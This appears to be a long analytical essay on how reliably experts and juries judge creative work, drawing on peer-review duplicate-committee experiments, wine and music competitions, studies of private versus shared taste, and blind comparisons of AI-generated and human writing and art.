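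What jurors see may also affect their verdicts. The Strad, a magazine about string playing, reports on a study in which the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay gave 1,164 volunteers recordings of the three finalists from each of ten major competitions. The volunteers included professional musicians, some of whom had judged competitions. The results suggested that sight matters more than sound in judging a performance. Judging partly by sight may not be a mistake, since concert audiences watch the pianist too.

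### Two panels, the same entries

The most direct test would be to give two similar juries the same shortlist. The Goncourt comes close, because high-school students award a second prize, the Goncourt des Lycéens, from the same list of books. But teenagers are a different kind of judge, so a different winner would not show that either jury is unreliable.

Musicians who enter several competitions provide a looser test. *Do Experts and Laypersons Differ* (Borowiecki, Asmat and Law, 2023) found that being ranked first by a jury did not predict winning future competitions, whereas winning an audience prize did. But the later competitions had different rivals as well as different jurors, and a musician may play better one year than the next.

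Wine allows a closer comparison, because bottles of the same wine can go to many competitions. Hodgson (2009) examined more than 4,000 wines entered in 13 US competitions. Of the 2,440 that entered more than three, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those gold medallists won nothing in another competition. Winning gold at one competition did not change a wine's chances of winning it at another. Luck alone could produce this many gold medallists, since a wine with a 10% chance of gold at each of six competitions has a 47% chance of winning at least one. The organiser of one competition called the findings "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*.

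The best-designed experiments come from NeurIPS, which sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, and Beygelzimer and colleagues describe the second, which was larger. Scientific papers are only an analogy for creative work. Reviewers can check a proof or an experiment, which should help them agree, but they also judge novelty and interest, and many are busy volunteers.

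| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after seeing reviews | not counted | 118 |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | about 50% | 51% |
| The same share if both had drawn lots | 74% | 77% |

In both years, a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Some of these disagreements were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for decisions the committees had marked as borderline, disagreement in 2021 fell from 23% of papers to 16%. But the 23% counts every withdrawn paper as an agreement, and without those papers it would be 27%.

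Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harshness, half of the variation in a 2014 reviewer's score was opinion that other reviewers did not share. They treat this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But the estimate is for a single reviewer's score, and each committee's average combined about three. By the Spearman-Brown formula, those averages should correlate at 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 implies a single-reviewer reliability of only 0.29, similar to the figures for Norwegian grant reviewers. The gap may exist because reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which would make their opinions look more widely shared than they were.

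More recent studies without duplicate committees support the same conclusion. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates that new reviewers would reverse between a fifth and a quarter of decisions at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and finds no clear trend between 2017 and 2025. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a different reviewer agreed 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.34.

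### Why the bottom is easier than the top

A paper that one NeurIPS committee rejected in 2021 had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other, while an accepted paper had a 51% chance of rejection. Rejections matched more often because the committees rejected more than three quarters of submissions, so most rejections would have matched by chance. Both kinds of decision were about a third of the way from the agreement expected by drawing lots to perfect agreement, so the gap doesn't show that committees are better at spotting bad papers than good ones.

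The committees' decisions were closer to chance at stricter acceptance rates. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated how much less the committees disagreed than two committees drawing lots would have. At the actual acceptance rate of 23%, they disagreed 35% less, and the figure was the same at a more generous rate of 34%. At an acceptance rate of 16%, they disagreed only 25% less. For the top 3%, the papers that a committee chose for a talk or a "spotlight", the figure was 8%. One committee picked 29 such papers and the other 25, and they had 3 in common. Each committee had rejected some of the other's top choices, nearly half of them overall.

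This happens because the best few entries are usually much closer to each other than to the rest. Suppose a prize attracts 100 entries whose consensus scores follow a bell curve, and each jury has five independent jurors with a single-judge reliability of 0.3. The table shows how often a jury would score the best entry above another entry, and how often two juries would rank those two entries in the same order.

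| Best entry compared with | One jury prefers the best entry | Two juries agree |
|---|---|---|
| The second best | 65% | 54% |
| The fifth best | 80% | 68% |
| The twentieth best | 96% | 92% |
| A middling entry | 99.5% | 99% |

The best entry is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above a middling one but only about 0.36 above the runner-up. A jury can therefore reject a mediocre novel with great confidence and still do little better than chance when choosing between the top two. Its chance of picking the best entry is lower than 65%, because that entry has to beat all its close rivals. Two juries would probably agree in a year when one entry was far better than the rest.

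Ginsburgh and Weyers propose that juries name about five works and reward them equally. They also admire the poet W. H. Auden, who refused to choose a winner in two of the years he judged the Yale Series of Younger Poets. With a list of five, juries wouldn't have to choose between first and second, but they would still have to choose between fifth and sixth, where luck matters just as much. A longer list is still more likely to include the best work.

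### Prizes and later reputation

Two juries could also agree and both be wrong, so researchers have compared winners with works still admired decades later. Ginsburgh compared the Oscar winners for best film from 1950 to 1980 with three lists of great films from the late 1990s. In 18 of the 31 years, the winner was not the film that now has the highest reputation. *Singin' in the Rain* appears on all three lists but was not nominated, while *The Greatest Show on Earth* won and appears on none.

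Ginsburgh and Weyers extended this to 66 ceremonies and 15 lists. Winners appeared on an average of 3.9 lists and the best losing nominee of each year on 4.5, which they take as evidence that winners are often no better than other nominees. This comparison is harsh because it sets the winner against whichever loser looks best in hindsight. The winner appeared on more lists than every losing nominee in 26 years and tied with the best of them in 9. A random choice among five nominees would have found an outright best film about 13 times at most. By this measure, the Academy often chose wrongly but did clearly better than chance.

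The Booker Prize, for novels in English, did worse. Ginsburgh counted the editions of each shortlisted book that came out 11 to 20 years after its nomination. Of the 14 winners between 1969 and 1982, three had more editions than every other book on their shortlist, two tied for the most, and nine had fewer than at least one rival. With about five books on each shortlist, a random pick would also have chosen the book with the most editions about three times. But editions are a crude measure of quality. Ian McEwan's *The Comfort of Strangers* had more than Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, which won in 1981.

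Cortes and Lawrence looked at citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores barely correlated with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The narrower range of quality among accepted papers may explain part of the difference.

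A prize also changes what happens to the winner, which complicates all these comparisons. In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours (2002) used the Brussels pianists' random playing order, which affected rank but not ability, to separate the effect of a high rank from the effect of being a better pianist. In Ginsburgh's later summary, each step up the ranking added about 2.4 points to a pianist's combined rating from twelve critics, on a scale of 0 to 48. The simple association between rank and rating was 1.5 points per step. If better pianists had simply ranked higher and gone on to better careers, removing the effect of ability should have shrunk the estimate, but it grew. However, the margins of error are wide, and the analysis also used the pianists' gender to predict rank, which is questionable because gender could affect a career in other ways.

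Lagios and Méon used the Goncourt's voting records to compare winning novels with those that came close. They estimate that the prize raises sales by 350%, or about 260,000 copies on average. They suggest this is because some readers first hear of the book through the prize, some take the prize as a sign of quality, and some want to read what other people will be talking about. The first reason fits their finding that the prize helped most when a book had sold few copies. So when the final vote is close, one juror's change of mind can decide which book sells hundreds of thousands more copies, and a book that sells so well has a better chance of being reprinted and remembered.

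Readers' ratings of a book can fall after it wins a prize. In *The Paradox of Publicity*, Kovács and Sharkey compared thousands of Goodreads reviews of 64 books that had won or been finalists for major prizes between 2007 and 2011. After the announcement, winners gained readers, but their ratings fell more than those of the finalists. Dawn put the drop at about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale over two years. Kovács and Sharkey attribute it to a change in readership rather than to poor choices by the juries. A prize attracts people who wouldn't normally read that kind of book, and many of them don't like it. Sharkey told Chicago Booth that the negative effect disappeared once their model accounted for readers' changing tastes and the book's greater popularity.

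Lagios and Méon found a similar pattern in France. Winning the Goncourt made negative Amazon reviews more likely, while the Goncourt des Lycéens, which students judge, raised sales with no visible effect on how favourable reviews were. They suggest that the students' tastes are closer to the public's than those of the ten experts on the Goncourt jury.

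## Is disagreement between experts error or taste?

The Consensual Assessment Technique handles disagreement between judges by averaging their scores. Others think the disagreement is itself informative. If one art director loves a poster and another hates it, each may be reporting a real and lasting response, and the average describes neither. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) take this view of AI-generated design in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*. They say professional disagreement reflects "genuine differences in taste, not measurement error".

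Experts' scores alone don't show whether a disagreement comes from error or taste. Suppose a publisher's two readers score a novel 9 and 3. If the second reader was tired and skimmed it, the publisher should ask for another reading. But if that reader can't stand unreliable narrators, another reading will produce another 3, and some of the book's buyers will probably feel the same way.

### Splitting a score into three parts

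To tell these cases apart, the simple model of consensus plus error needs one more term:

score = shared taste + private taste + random error

Shared taste is the consensus score, and random error is whatever would change if the same judge scored the same work again. Leaving aside differences in how harshly judges score, the correlation between two judges' scores shows how much of the variation in scores comes from shared taste, because shared taste is the only reason they correlate. The correlation between one judge's first and second scores shows how much comes from shared and private taste together, because both stay the same when the judge scores the work again.

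Suppose two readers' scores for a set of stories correlate at 0.33, and each reader's scores correlate at 0.70 with the same reader's scores a few weeks later. Then 33% of the variance is shared taste, 37% is private taste (0.70 − 0.33) and 30% is error. If the repeat correlation were 0.35 instead, the readers would disagree with each other just as much, but private taste would account for only 2% of the variance and error for 65%.

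In the first case, even a perfect consensus score would correlate with one reader's stable liking at only √(0.33 / 0.70), or 0.69, while a single rating from that reader would correlate at √0.70, or 0.84. A designer would therefore learn more about what one client will like by asking the client once than by surveying a thousand other people.

For someone who wants the consensus, private taste is noise just as error is, and only adding readers reduces it. The average of two readers' scores has a reliability of 0.50, while one reader who rescored the stories indefinitely could not exceed 0.47. The Spearman-Brown formula works equally well whether judges disagree because of taste or error, so the dispute is really about whether people need the average, rather than how many judges make it repeatable.

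Repeat scores are an imperfect test. A judge who remembers the first score may repeat it, so an error in that score gets counted as taste. If the gap is a year, the judge's taste may have changed, and the change gets counted as error. Consistency also doesn't show that a preference is well founded. A judge who always misses irony, or always favours long stories, will be as consistent as one with a considered liking for plain prose, and the calculation counts all three as private taste.

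### Faces, paintings and voices

Hönekopp introduced this method to research on beauty in 2006, using ratings of facial attractiveness, and found that shared and private taste contributed about equally. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) applied it to art. In that study, 95 women, mostly psychology students, rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, then rated them all again a week later. About half the women rated by their own taste, and the rest tried to predict what other people would like.

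The table shows the split for the women who used their own taste, calculated from the paper's variance figures after excluding differences in harshness. The last two rows use correlations from *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, where raters also judged the same faces twice.

| Judgment | Shared | Private | Error | Correlation between a perfect consensus score and one judge's stable view |
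|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for abstract paintings | 19% | 55% | 27% | 0.51 |
| Attractiveness of men's faces | 50% | 29% | 21% | 0.80 |
| Dominance of faces | 37% | 25% | 38% | 0.77 |
| Gender of faces | 79% | 8% | 13% | 0.95 |

Disagreement about the paintings was mostly taste. Private taste made up about three quarters of the stable part of the painting ratings, compared with roughly 40% for faces. Two individual women's ratings of the paintings correlated at only about 0.2, but the average ratings still had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92.

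The women who tried to predict other people's taste did well with faces, where their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the women who used their own taste. For paintings the correlation was 0.64, and the predictions varied a lot from one woman to another. Asking jurors to set their own taste aside may therefore achieve little if they have no clear idea of what others like, though experts might have a better idea than these students did.

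Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared more kinds of images by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated these correlations from the open data as 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.4 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. People repeated their own ratings about equally well for all of these, so carelessness can't explain why they agreed less about art. Their responses to art probably depended more on individual taste.

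Preferences for singing voices are also highly individual. Bruder and colleagues had 62 listeners rate 22 trained singers performing in several styles, and found this in every style. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, listeners' ratings of pop singers had a Krippendorff's alpha of just 0.16, but the average ratings of a German and an American group were highly correlated. An average can therefore be very repeatable even when it predicts any one listener's ratings poorly. In *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, some viewers' ratings of dance films even correlated negatively with the group's average, although chance could produce a few such cases.

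These studies show that private taste is real and can be large. They are weaker evidence about expert judges, because they mostly collected ordinary people's ratings of how much they liked something or how attractive it was. A critic can dislike a painting and still think it good. If experts can separate liking from quality, private taste may affect their judgments of quality less.

### Schools of thought

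Some tastes are shared within groups of readers. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), 53 readers used their own standards to grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. Of the papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades. The median correlation between readers, 0.31, is more informative, because with 53 readers a few outliers are enough to fill most of the scale.

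More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or individual readers' preferences, which the study combined in one figure. The rest included substantial agreement about which papers were good. Diederich and colleagues then found five groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. These "schools of thought" explained most of the systematic differences in standards.

Shared taste can be detected without repeat grading. Random errors aren't correlated across readers, so if a dozen readers favour the same papers against the majority, they probably share a preference. But detecting this requires many readers and papers. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had only 20 readers and 38 essays. They found a large general factor and three weak groups, and thought the groups might be due to chance.

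The choice of panel matters more when judges belong to different schools of thought. Suppose one school prefers essay A and another prefers essay B. A panel with three members of the first school and two of the second may rank A higher, and replacing one member could reverse the result. Recruiting from several professions may not fix this. In the 1961 study, readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so the schools probably didn't match professions very closely.

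### The Human Creativity Benchmark

Hopkins and colleagues asked whether professional designers disagree about AI work in the same way. They recruited 28 professionals in 13 countries to judge ad images, brand images, product videos, landing pages (the first page a visitor sees after clicking an advert) and desktop apps. The prompts for each kind of work covered three stages: ideation (new directions), mockup (a developed version of one direction) and refinement (specific edits).

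In each domain, about five judges worked through six prompts per stage. Four AI models had answered each prompt, and the judges saw the results in random order without the models' names. For each prompt, a judge first compared all six pairs of results and explained what had influenced the choices. The judge then rated each result from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal. The paper reports 5,940 comparisons, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written responses, although its description of the released data lists only 3,174 comparisons.

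The researchers expected most agreement on prompt adherence, which judges can check against the prompt, and least on visual appeal. They also expected agreement to change between stages. They report how well the judges' rankings agreed (Kendall's W) for all three stages in two of the domains:

| | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

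These values overstate agreement, because five judges ranking at random would average a W of about 0.20. If each W compares five judges, the average correlation between two judges' rankings rose from 0.18 to 0.44 for ad images and fell from 0.36 to 0.17 for landing pages.

Hopkins and colleagues attribute the rise in agreement to a shift towards things that judges can check. Typography accounted for 3% of the comments on ad images at the ideation stage and about 34% at refinement. Agreement on landing pages fell because all four models produced working pages by refinement, so judges chose by personal preference.

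The judges' comments give some support to the idea that disagreement reflects taste. One judge of desktop apps admitted to going by "personal opinion and taste". One reviewer thought an AI-generated ad looked like luxury fashion photography, and another thought it looked cheap. Judges who give such specific reasons are probably not scoring at random, but people can also give good reasons for an opinion they wouldn't hold a week later.

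Smaller differences in quality, which also lower agreement on shortlists, could explain the landing-page result equally well. The gap between the best and worst models' average usability ratings shrank from 1.03 points at ideation to 0.20 at refinement. For ad images, where agreement rose, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.70. The gaps aren't independent evidence, since averages also move closer together when judges disagree, but they show that a fall in W doesn't necessarily mean taste played a larger role.

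The study also reports Krippendorff's alpha for each model in each domain and stage. Of the 60 values, 22 are below 0.10 and 12 are negative. All four landing-page alphas at the ideation stage are close to zero, even though that stage had the higher W for landing pages. Both results could hold if judges agreed about which model was best but not about which of one model's pages were best. However, with about five judges and six prompts, each alpha is a very rough estimate, and differences in how harshly judges score also lower it.

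One would expect near-zero agreement whether the judges had strong private tastes or were guessing. To tell which, the researchers would have needed judges to score some of the same work twice, and they describe no such repeats. The ratings that followed the comparisons are a poor substitute, because each judge had just seen a ranking based on their own choices.

The claim that different rating scales separate standards from taste is also hard to check. Hopkins and colleagues say agreement was consistently higher for prompt adherence than for visual appeal but don't give the figures. At refinement, ratings for usability and visual appeal correlated at 0.82, so the judges hardly treated them as separate qualities.

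No model led all three stages in any domain, so the researchers argue against reducing creative quality to one ranking. In product videos, for example, Google's Veo 3.1 won most comparisons at ideation, Kling 3.0 Pro at mockup and Grok Imagine at refinement. Looking at each stage separately is good advice for someone choosing a tool, but with panels this small, some changes of leader would happen by chance. The researchers say the small number of judges limits the statistical significance of their results.

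All the authors work for Contra, a marketplace for independent creatives that also supplied the judges. The company has an obvious interest in the conclusion that individual professionals' judgments are worth collecting. That is no reason to dismiss the data, which are public, but the study's firm statement that disagreement is not measurement error goes beyond what its design can show. Given the research on art, I still expect a good part of the disagreement to be taste.

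### Predicting one judge or the whole panel

Another way to detect private taste without repeat scores is to check whether a judge's past scores predict that judge's scores for new works better than other people's scores do. If they do, the judge's disagreement can't all be random, because nobody can predict random error.

In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had experts in language technology, computer science and materials chemistry score about 300 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents. The experts used a shared rubric with six criteria, but their agreement was often close to zero. Krippendorff's alpha for whether an idea met a real need was −0.23 in language technology and 0.05 in materials chemistry. Agreement on innovativeness was higher, at 0.33 and 0.46.

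The researchers then had LLM judges predict each expert's scores. One version was given only the rubric. An "aggregate" version was also given up to nine examples scored by other experts, and a "personalised" version up to nine scored by the expert whose scores it was predicting. The personalised version's predictions were usually the closest, and the researchers conclude that experts have consistent standards of their own.

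Some of this advantage may come from matching the expert's harshness. A judge that has seen an expert's low marks can learn to mark low without learning which ideas the expert prefers. In one case, the expert and the personalised judge both gave an idea 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The aggregate judge gave it 4, though the two judges described the idea in much the same way.

A fairer test is whether the LLM judge picks the same ideas as the expert, since harshness doesn't affect which ideas a judge ranks in the top half. The table shows the share of each expert's top half that the LLM judge also put in its top half.

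| Criterion | Aggregate | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Technical validity | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Innovativeness | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Need validity | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Market size | 0.49 | 0.67 |

Personalising predictions helped a lot with technical validity and market size, which suggests that experts have stable individual views on these criteria. It made predictions worse for innovativeness, the criterion closest to originality. Perhaps experts' standards for innovativeness are similar enough that other people's examples are just as useful.

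The comparison also puts averaging at a slight disadvantage, because the aggregate judge was given single scores from various experts, with their errors and differences in harshness, rather than the average of several experts' scores for each idea. A judge given those averages might have done better.

### When to report the spread

Averaging the judges' scores is enough when the goal is to measure consensus. A researcher comparing two groups of stories, or a magazine choosing one story for a broad readership, can treat individual taste as noise, provided the judges resemble the intended readers. The average is less useful when different people can be given different works. If four editors score one story 9, 9, 3 and 3 and another 6, 6, 6 and 6, both average 6, but a website that recommends stories to individual readers would probably do better with the first.

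*Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?* proposes sorting works into five categories by the spread of their scores as well as the average, which could pick out such works. For instance, a work in the top tenth counts as "unambiguously creative" if the standard deviation of its scores is below 0.25 and "ambiguously creative" if it is above 1. These cutoffs are examples, to be adapted to the scale and the number of works. The most contested category contains works with middling averages and the widest spread.

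The paper tries this on imaginary creatures that 872 American eighth-graders drew and described. Three teaching artists rated each creature. One student's creature was a book called Smile, which two raters scored 4 out of 5 and the third scored 1. Another student left the picture blank and explained that the creature was a ghost. A rater could reasonably see this as clever or as avoiding the task.

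The third rater's 1 for the book might reflect a firm view that a book isn't a creature, or it might be a hasty reading. The paper suggests discussing the raters' reasons with them, which would help, though less than having them rescore the contested works mixed in with others.

Suppose the readers' scores in the worked example have a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale. Private taste and error make up 67% of the variance, so the readers' scores for a typical story will have a standard deviation of about 1.6. With five readers, about one story in twenty will exceed 2.5 by chance, even if no story is more divisive than any other. A standard deviation of 2 for one story is therefore not good evidence that the story is unusually divisive.

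Researchers could settle much of this dispute with little extra work by asking judges to score the same works twice. If ten judges each rescored 20 works a few weeks later, in a new order and without seeing their old scores, researchers could use the 200 repeat judgments to estimate how much of the disagreement was error. They should also publish each judge's scores, because readers can't tell from an average how much the judges disagreed.

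## How do experts and prize juries judge AI work?

The designers in the Human Creativity Benchmark compared AI models with one another. Researchers compare AI work with human work by mixing the two, hiding who made what and asking judges which they prefer. Expert judges and lay readers often have different preferences, and extra training for the model can reverse the experts' preference.

An early example, now mostly of historical interest, is the Torrance Test of Creative Writing from 2024. The computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote 14 pass/fail tests for a short story, such as whether its ending feels earned. Ten creative writers applied them to 48 stories, some by professional authors and the rest by the chatbots of the time. The professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the chatbots' stories. Tests like these can show where a story falls short,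 which a single CAT rating can't, but they also require judges to apply the researchers' idea of a good story.

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that such studies mostly compare AI with award-winning professionals. They compared it with ordinary people instead. Sixty people in the UK and 60 language models wrote stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Lay readers rated the models' stories as more creative than the people's, but the two expert judges, graduate psychology students with experience of creative writing, did not.

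The lay readers gave higher ratings to texts with more complex language, including those with more words, while the experts paid more attention to meaning. The lay ratings may therefore partly reflect length. However, the expert panel consisted of two psychology students, which is weak evidence of what experts think.

### Imitating famous authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a later study with far more judges, compared three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) with 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers and models had the same task, to write an excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Marilynne Robinson. The prompts described the content in detail.

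Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt side by side, without knowing which was which. They chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The 28 writers judged as experts, though never their own excerpts, and 516 college-educated people judged as lay readers. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

The researchers tested the models in two conditions. In the first, the models worked from the instructions and some sample passages. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 of the authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt.

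| | Expert judges | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, closer to the style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted models, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model, closer to the style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model, better written | 58% | 70% |

The paper gives the shares for the fine-tuned model, and those for the prompted models can be calculated from its odds ratios. For writing quality, the experts' odds ratio was 0.13, which the paper overstates as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. The ratio divides the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that a reader picks the human one. Because readers choose between only two excerpts, these odds are inverses, so the ratio is the square of the AI excerpt's odds. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, which means that experts picked the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one. The same calculation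 reproduces all four shares that the paper gives for the fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict on both style and quality, but much more clearly on style. The 95% confidence interval around the 58% runs from about 52% to 63%. Lay readers, who had already leaned towards the prompted models' writing, preferred the fine-tuned models' writing by a wide margin. Readers as a whole preferred the AI's writing for 28 of the 30 authors, so the result did not depend on a few who are easy to imitate.

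### How far the readers agreed

Experts agreed on writing quality much more than lay readers did. In the comparisons with prompted models, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among lay readers. If chance agreement is 50%, this means that two experts who compared the same pair agreed about 70% of the time, and two lay readers about 54%.

One lay reader's choice therefore barely predicts another's. The average is still precise, with a confidence interval from about 55% to 59%, because there were so many choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to diverse tastes, but they report no repeat judgments that could rule out careless reading.

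After fine-tuning, the experts' kappa for quality rose to 0.67, meaning they agreed on roughly five pairs in six, even though their choices split 58 to 42 between AI and human. They must have agreed that the AI excerpt was better in many pairs and worse in many others. Their judgments seem to have depended more on the particular excerpts than on whether a person or a model had written them.

Fine-tuning also made the AI's prose much harder to recognise. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text came from a language model, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. The higher the probability Pangram gave that a prompted excerpt was AI-written, the less the experts liked it. This link was much weaker among lay readers. Cliché density accounted for only about 16% of the link among experts, so something else in the prose also put them off.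 Perhaps they also recognised the writing as AI-generated and marked it down for that.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a companion study with 28 expert judges and 131 lay readers. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62% of comparisons with fine-tuned models. Lay readers preferred the AI excerpts in both cases. The experts appear to be the same 28 people as in the larger study, so this is not an independent replication.

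The study's main addition is the reasons readers gave. Lay readers mostly wrote about flow and clarity, and often praised an excerpt for being easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. So the two groups were probably judging different qualities, rather than the same qualities with different amounts of skill.

The contest favoured the fine-tuned model in some ways. The human writers had to imitate another author's voice on an assigned subject, while the model had trained on everything that author had published. The writers might have done better with their own best fiction. They were also early in their careers, aged 25 to 35, and the companion paper lists nearly all of them as master's degree candidates. On the other hand, all three models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help to write well.

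### What an excerpt leaves out

Chakrabarty and colleagues say they used short excerpts because an excerpt isolates the voice and style that a writer has to sustain over a longer work, and because the models of the time could not keep plot and theme coherent over thousands of words. The study's main limit is that it doesn't test this coherence. A reader of 450 words can't tell whether a clue in the first chapter is resolved in the last, or whether a vivid character becomes tiresome after a hundred pages. The detailed prompts also specified much of what should happen, which left the writers and the models less to decide.

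So the result is about short passages of prose. These matter, since an editor may give up on a manuscript after a page, but the result doesn't show that readers would prefer a novel by the fine-tuned model. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it at $81, about 0.3% of what their writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. That estimate leaves out the human work of turning the raw text into a publishable book.

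Judging works in pairs also hides repetition across works. Among the five-sentence stories Ismayilzada and colleagues collected, the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in those written by people. A reader who saw one of the models' stories couldn't notice this, but an editor who read fifty in a week would, and might well rate the last ones lower than the first.

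### Guessing who wrote it

Judges still guess who made a work when the author's identity is hidden, and their guesses correlate with their ratings. In Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, 230 people read ten poems, five by human poets and five by AI. They rated each poem on 14 qualities and then said whether they thought a human or AI had written it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalysed the data in *Beauty Is Human* (2026) and found that readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave it on the seven-point scale, after allowing for differences between readers and between poems. This also held for the AI poems, which readers rated higher on average than the human ones.

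Such a link has at least two possible explanations. Readers may enjoy a poem more if they believe a person wrote it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. Porter and Machery's experiment gives some evidence for the first, because they told two other groups of participants who the author was. The effect of being told was about as large as the gap in ratings between poems that readers believed were human and poems they believed were AI. Since the experimenters controlled what those groups were told, this effect shows that belief can shift ratings. But readers who had to guess may still have taken their enjoyment as a sign of a human author.

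The order of guessing and rating doesn't seem to matter much. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Marklová, Vinš and colleagues asked 126 Czech speakers to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each piece of verse, and then to rate it. The readers guessed correctly 45.8% of the time, slightly below chance. They gave lower ratings to verse they believed was by AI, although the AI verse was rated as highly as the human verse or higher. Readers with a literary background were no better at guessing, but only nine of the 126 had an advanced or professional one.

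Chen and colleagues found the same link for pictures in an online test of more than 11,000 people. Respondents judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-made, then named a favourite. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other respondents judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. Even among the respondents most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite.

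These were mostly ordinary readers and viewers, and experienced jurors may be better at recognising AI work. The two experts in the five-sentence study did much better than the lay readers. Still, a juror's admiration for a story is weak evidence that a person wrote it, and a juror who suspects AI may mark a story down for that reason alone. Researchers running blind comparisons could ask each judge at the end to guess which works were made by AI, then check how much of the preference remains among judges who guessed wrong.

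### Prizes that knew about the AI

Prize juries read whole works, so their verdicts complement the excerpt studies. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists prizewinning works known or suspected to involve AI.

The organisers of a 2023 science-fiction contest in the Chinese province of Jiangsu invited Shen Yang to enter "The Land of Machine Memories" and deliberately did not tell the judges how it was made. AI had produced the title, prose, illustrations and pen name over 66 rounds of prompting. The story won a second prize.

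This is close to a proper blind test, but awards were easy to win. According to Yu, 18 stories shared second prize and 90 of roughly 200 entries received some award, so an average entry had nearly an even chance of winning something. The test also covered only one AI story, and Shen had steered the model through all 66 rounds.

The Hoshi Award, a Japanese science-fiction prize run by the newspaper company Nikkei, accepted non-human entries from its first edition in 2013. Its judges don't receive entrants' personal details, and the rules for the 2026 award allowed one entry per person. According to Nikkei's announcement of the winners, *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026), 491 of the 2,107 entries were partly AI-made, up from 93 the year before. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, including the Grand Prix winner.

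AI entries made up 23% of the field and won 75% of these prizes. If they had been as likely to win as the others, they would have won three or more of the four prizes only about 4% of the time. But four prizes are very few, and the 491 seem to include entries to the junior division, so the AI share among adults may have been higher. The stories labeled "partly AI-made" also used AI in very different ways. According to Yu, the Grand Prix winner apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease, so that win is no evidence that AI can write a prizewinning story. Another winner, Rino Takinouchi, started from material that ChatGPT had written, corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic, and gave the story a new ending.

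The same range appears in other prizes on Yu's list where the makers themselves have said that they used AI:

| Work | Prize | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| *Výsledky vzniku* | Slovak prize for the best original poetry book, 2021 | Wrote the poems, which two people selected and lightly edited |
| *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* | Akutagawa Prize, 2024 | Contributed to about one page of 143 |
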